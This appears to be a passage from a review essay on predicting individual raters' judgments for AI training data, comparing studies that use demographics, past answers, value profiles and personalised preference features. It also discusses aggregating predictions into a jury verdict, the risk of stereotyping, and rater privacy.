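In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Their network contains several small subnetworks, called experts. For each rating, a gate selects two or three experts based on the text and the rater's code and demographics. The training objective favours selecting different experts for different groups, so one expert might specialize in the judgments of older raters.

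Their model was the most accurate for nearly all demographic groups on toxicity, offensiveness and patients' views of doctors. It roughly matched the best models for some groups on politeness. A version of Llama 3.1 did better on chatbot safety.

These results conflict less with the findings of Orlikowski and colleagues than they appear to. Xu and colleagues split the data by text, so many of the test raters had also supplied training data. The overlap was 85% to 92% in four datasets and 40% in the toxicity dataset. Their main comparison didn't include a version of their network without demographics. One of the models their network beat was jury learning, which also uses the text, rater codes and demographics, so its advantage over jury learning must come from how it uses the information or how the researchers trained it.

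| Study | What the researchers compared | Raters in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Groups with no rater information | Mostly known | Error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Groups and codes with groups alone | Mostly known | Error fell from 0.81 to 0.61 |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Groups and individual layers with individual layers alone | Known | No significant gain |
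| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Demographics and identifying numbers with numbers alone | Known | No substantial gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Demographics with text alone | New | Negligible gain |
| Xu and colleagues | A new network using codes and demographics with other models | 40–92% known | Better on three of five datasets |

The toxicity result is the best evidence that demographics can help, since most of the test raters were new. The toxicity dataset has over 17,000 raters, which makes group patterns easier to learn, and it records their politics and LGBTQ status. The five datasets in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues had 104 to 1,481 raters each, and the model received only four characteristics of each rater.

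### Why past answers make traits redundant

A standard statistical formula shows how the value of a trait fades as a rater's answers accumulate. Measure each answer by how far it is above or below the average rating for its text. The best estimate of a rater's general leaning is then

(n × rater's own average + k × group's average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of past answers. The constant k is the variance of one person's answers around their own average divided by the variance of people's averages within the group. If the two standard deviations are 30 and 10 points, k is 30²/10² = 9.

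Suppose one group averages 5 points higher than everyone else. Knowing that a new rater belongs to this group moves the estimate by 5 points. The shift falls to 2.5 points after the rater has given nine answers, about 1.5 after 22, and 0.4 after 100. Orlikowski and colleagues had about 22 ratings per person in their 2023 study, so those ratings already gave their basic model most of the information that group membership could have added.

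The same numbers help explain the weak results for new raters. If half of all raters belong to the group, a 5-point gap explains less than 1% of the variance in single answers. Even a model that had learned the gap perfectly would be only slightly more accurate than one that ignored it.

The makeup of the pool can do harm even when individual raters are hard to predict, because a trait with a low R² can still shift an average. In the skewed pool for the dying father's case, knowing who has the trait raises the share of correct guesses only from 51.6% to 54.4%.

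### Moral labels from 23 raters

Toxicity and politeness involve moral judgment only indirectly. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for five moral foundations. For each foundation, the raters marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Most tweets had three or four raters, and agreement was low to moderate.

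The researchers compared three models based on BERT, a small language model:

- The plain model makes the same prediction for every rater.
- The bias model adds three numbers for each rater, which make each label more or less likely whatever the tweet contains.
- The richer model gives each rater a separate layer with 771 numbers, so raters can respond differently to different features of a tweet.

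| Foundation | Plain model's score (F1) | Points gained by the bias model | Points gained by the richer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The simple bias accounts for about 40% of the richer model's improvement, averaged over the five foundations. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with how often each rater had used each label, relative to the average, the model performed about as well. Raters therefore differ partly in how readily they see morality in a tweet. The rest of the difference depends on content, and the biases also vary between foundations. For example, two raters who both tended to see harm in tweets about care had opposite tendencies for fairness.

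The richer model needs a lot of data per person. Each rater in this dataset gave about 5,600 labels on average, compared with about 22 in the 2023 toxicity study. The Community Alignment dataset has about 65 comparisons per person, so a developer using similar preference data would probably have to settle for something closer to the bias model.

Better prediction of individuals did not produce better predictions of the combined label. Ren and colleagues had each model predict all 23 raters' labels for a tweet, averaged the predicted probabilities and compared the average with the dataset's combined label. The bias model did about as well as a plain model trained on combined labels, but the richer model did substantially worse. They attribute the richer model's worse performance to noise, because many raters had never labelled tweets on similar topics.

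The test may also have understated the richer model's accuracy. The combined label reflects only the few people who labelled a given tweet, whereas the prediction covers all 23 people in the pool. If those few were unusually quick to see moral content, an accurate prediction for the whole pool would count as a mistake. In jury learning, by contrast, Gordon and colleagues compared predictions for ten people with those same people's actual ratings.

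### Describing a rater's values in words

A learned code is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, and a new rater doesn't have one. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces the code with a written description of the rater's values. One language model reads some of a person's past answers and summarizes the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for profanity and discomfort with stereotypes. A second model uses this summary, called a value profile, to predict the person's other answers.

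The second model was trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half. Each kind of information was scored by how much it increased the log probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer. Across four large datasets, past answers were the most informative. Value profiles kept over 70% of that information. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where they did better than value profiles because they included party affiliation.

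These results are compatible with the failure to predict new raters in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues. Sorensen and colleagues also tested new raters, but they gave their model at least two past answers from each one. In PluriHarms, too, a person's past ratings predicted their other ratings better than a written summary of their values did.

In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, sorting raters by their profiles into two types kept 60% of the information. One type was highly tolerant of offensive language, and the other was sensitive to potential harm. With four types, each had a similar mix of demographic groups. A developer who balanced the pool by age, gender and ethnicity could therefore still have too many people of one type.

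The evidence is thinner for moral judgments and chatbot preferences. In the dataset of moral judgments, Sorensen and colleagues used about 4,500 values, rights and duties as the "raters" instead of people. In one example, they told the model to predict from a strong belief in individual liberty, and it gave a 92% probability that choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. This shows that the model can apply a stated value, but not that it can predict what a person who holds that value will say. They also tested preferences from PRISM, but that sample was small and the results were noisy.

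### Learning one preference at a time

Developers can also limit which differences between raters a model learns. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an automated method to find features that distinguish the answers in preference datasets, such as emojis, refusals or an optimistic tone. For Community Alignment, they then estimated how much the effect of each feature varied from rater to rater:

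P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference).

Here σ converts the total into a probability. Each rater has their own β, which is positive if the feature attracts them and negative if it puts them off.

Raters differed most on formatting. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The standard deviation of β was 0.42 for formatting and at most 0.22 for any other feature.

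Movva and colleagues estimated the average β from people who had supplied few comparisons, then adjusted it for each of the more active raters using up to 16 of their conversations. As in the formula above, a person's estimate starts at the average and moves towards their own answers as data accumulate. Personalizing this one feature improved the AUC for predicting the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Choosing conversations whose answers differed strongly in format made learning faster.

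They recommend personalizing low-risk features like this one, but not political or value-laden ones, because a model that learns a user's politics could trap the user in an echo chamber. The restriction is sensible for a consumer product, but it leaves moral disagreements unresolved. The model can give the dying father's daughter paragraphs if she prefers them, but it still needs some other way to choose between answers A and B.

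### What to expect from psychological traits

None of these studies used personality, autistic traits, alexithymia or psychopathic traits to predict ratings. Ren and colleagues did not have access to the information that the tweet dataset's creators had collected on raters' politics and moral values. Xu and colleagues came closest with their doctor–patient data, where the model's input also included how much each rater trusted doctors.

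Correlations from earlier research give a rough idea of what traits could add for new raters. If a trait has a correlation of r with people's average judgment, knowing it reduces the typical error in predicting that average by a fraction of

1 − √(1 − r²).

Knowing raters' psychopathic traits reduces the error in predicting their responses to sacrificial dilemmas by 1.3% (r = 0.16). Knowing their racist beliefs reduces the error in predicting their ratings of anti-Black posts by 18% (r = −0.57). An attitude closely tied to the task could therefore be worth measuring, while a general personality trait would add very little. Consistent with this, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics.

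Traits might predict a rater's answers better when combined with the content of the text. If people low in sensitivity to norms differ from others mainly when a prompt involves killing, a single adjustment for that trait across all prompts would miss the difference. But estimating separate adjustments for different kinds of prompts takes many more raters, and a few dozen of a rater's past answers might provide the same information at lower cost.

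### Combining the predictions

Even perfect predictions would leave a developer with conflicting judgments. Suppose a model predicts that five of twelve jurors would rate a comment's toxicity 3 and the other seven would rate it 0. The average is 1.25, which counts as toxic under the threshold Gordon and colleagues use, but a majority vote would label the comment "not toxic".

Someone must also choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's issues. This works best when one group is clearly the target of abuse. In the dying father's case, terminally ill people, disabled people, doctors and religious believers could all claim a special stake or special knowledge, and the verdict might depend on which group the jury was weighted towards.

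Giving each user the answer the model predicts they would prefer avoids the need for a common verdict, but the answer can also affect other people. For example, if the model learns from a daughter's past answers that she opposes assisted dying and advises her to refuse her father's request for it, he bears much of the consequence.

Gordon and colleagues, like Coyne, warn that a company could use such a body to escape blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the makeup of the jury and letting outsiders try other juries, so that people can challenge the choice of jury.

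### Stereotypes and privacy

A model that relies on the trait part makes the same prediction for everyone with the same trait. The error is greatest when a developer turns these predictions into yes-or-no votes. In the dying father's case, 60% of people with the trait and 48% of everyone else support A. If the developer counts each person's most likely choice as their vote, those figures become 100% and 0%. When 10% of the population has the trait, predicted support for A falls from 49.2% to 10%. Keeping the probabilities avoids this error, but the prediction is still wrong for a rater who has the trait and opposes hastening death.

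Language models that play a described person can have similar problems. Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate texts as people with particular demographics would. For politeness and doctor–patient conversations, always predicting the dataset's average rating was more accurate than any of the models. The best model beat this baseline on the other three datasets, but Xu and colleagues warn that such simulations can reduce groups to stereotypes and should never replace real people's judgments.

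A simulated rater can be consistent without being accurate. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two language models 1,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a retiree in Auckland who holds Sunday barbecues. The descriptions changed how the models labelled toxic posts, and the differences between selected personas reappeared when the researchers repeated the task 30 times. But because the people were imaginary, the researchers could not check a persona's labels against the ratings of the person described. For one of the two models, labels generated without a persona generally matched the human majority better than labels generated with one.

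Models based on past answers avoid some stereotypes, but they can also be wrong about people. A rater who accepts many offensive comments might value free speech, be used to rough language or be paying little attention. A value profile may arbitrarily reflect only one of these explanations. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles. Raters could then correct such mistakes, but they could also claim more flattering values than the ones that guide their ratings.

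Collecting even a few personal details can put raters' privacy at risk. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, four ordinary characteristics were enough to single out some raters, and adding an autism diagnosis or a psychopathy score would single out many more. Gordon and colleagues raise the same concern about sexual orientation, which may be important for choosing a jury but could harm raters if it leaks.

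Past answers can also reveal things that raters never disclosed. In the survey of political opinions, Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into types by their answers alone, and one type consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives. Psychological traits would be harder to infer where they are only weakly linked to moral judgments, but wrongly guessing that someone has strong psychopathic traits could also harm them. Removing names and questionnaire scores doesn't eliminate this risk if the dataset still links all of a person's answers, and a model needs those links to learn how that person judges.
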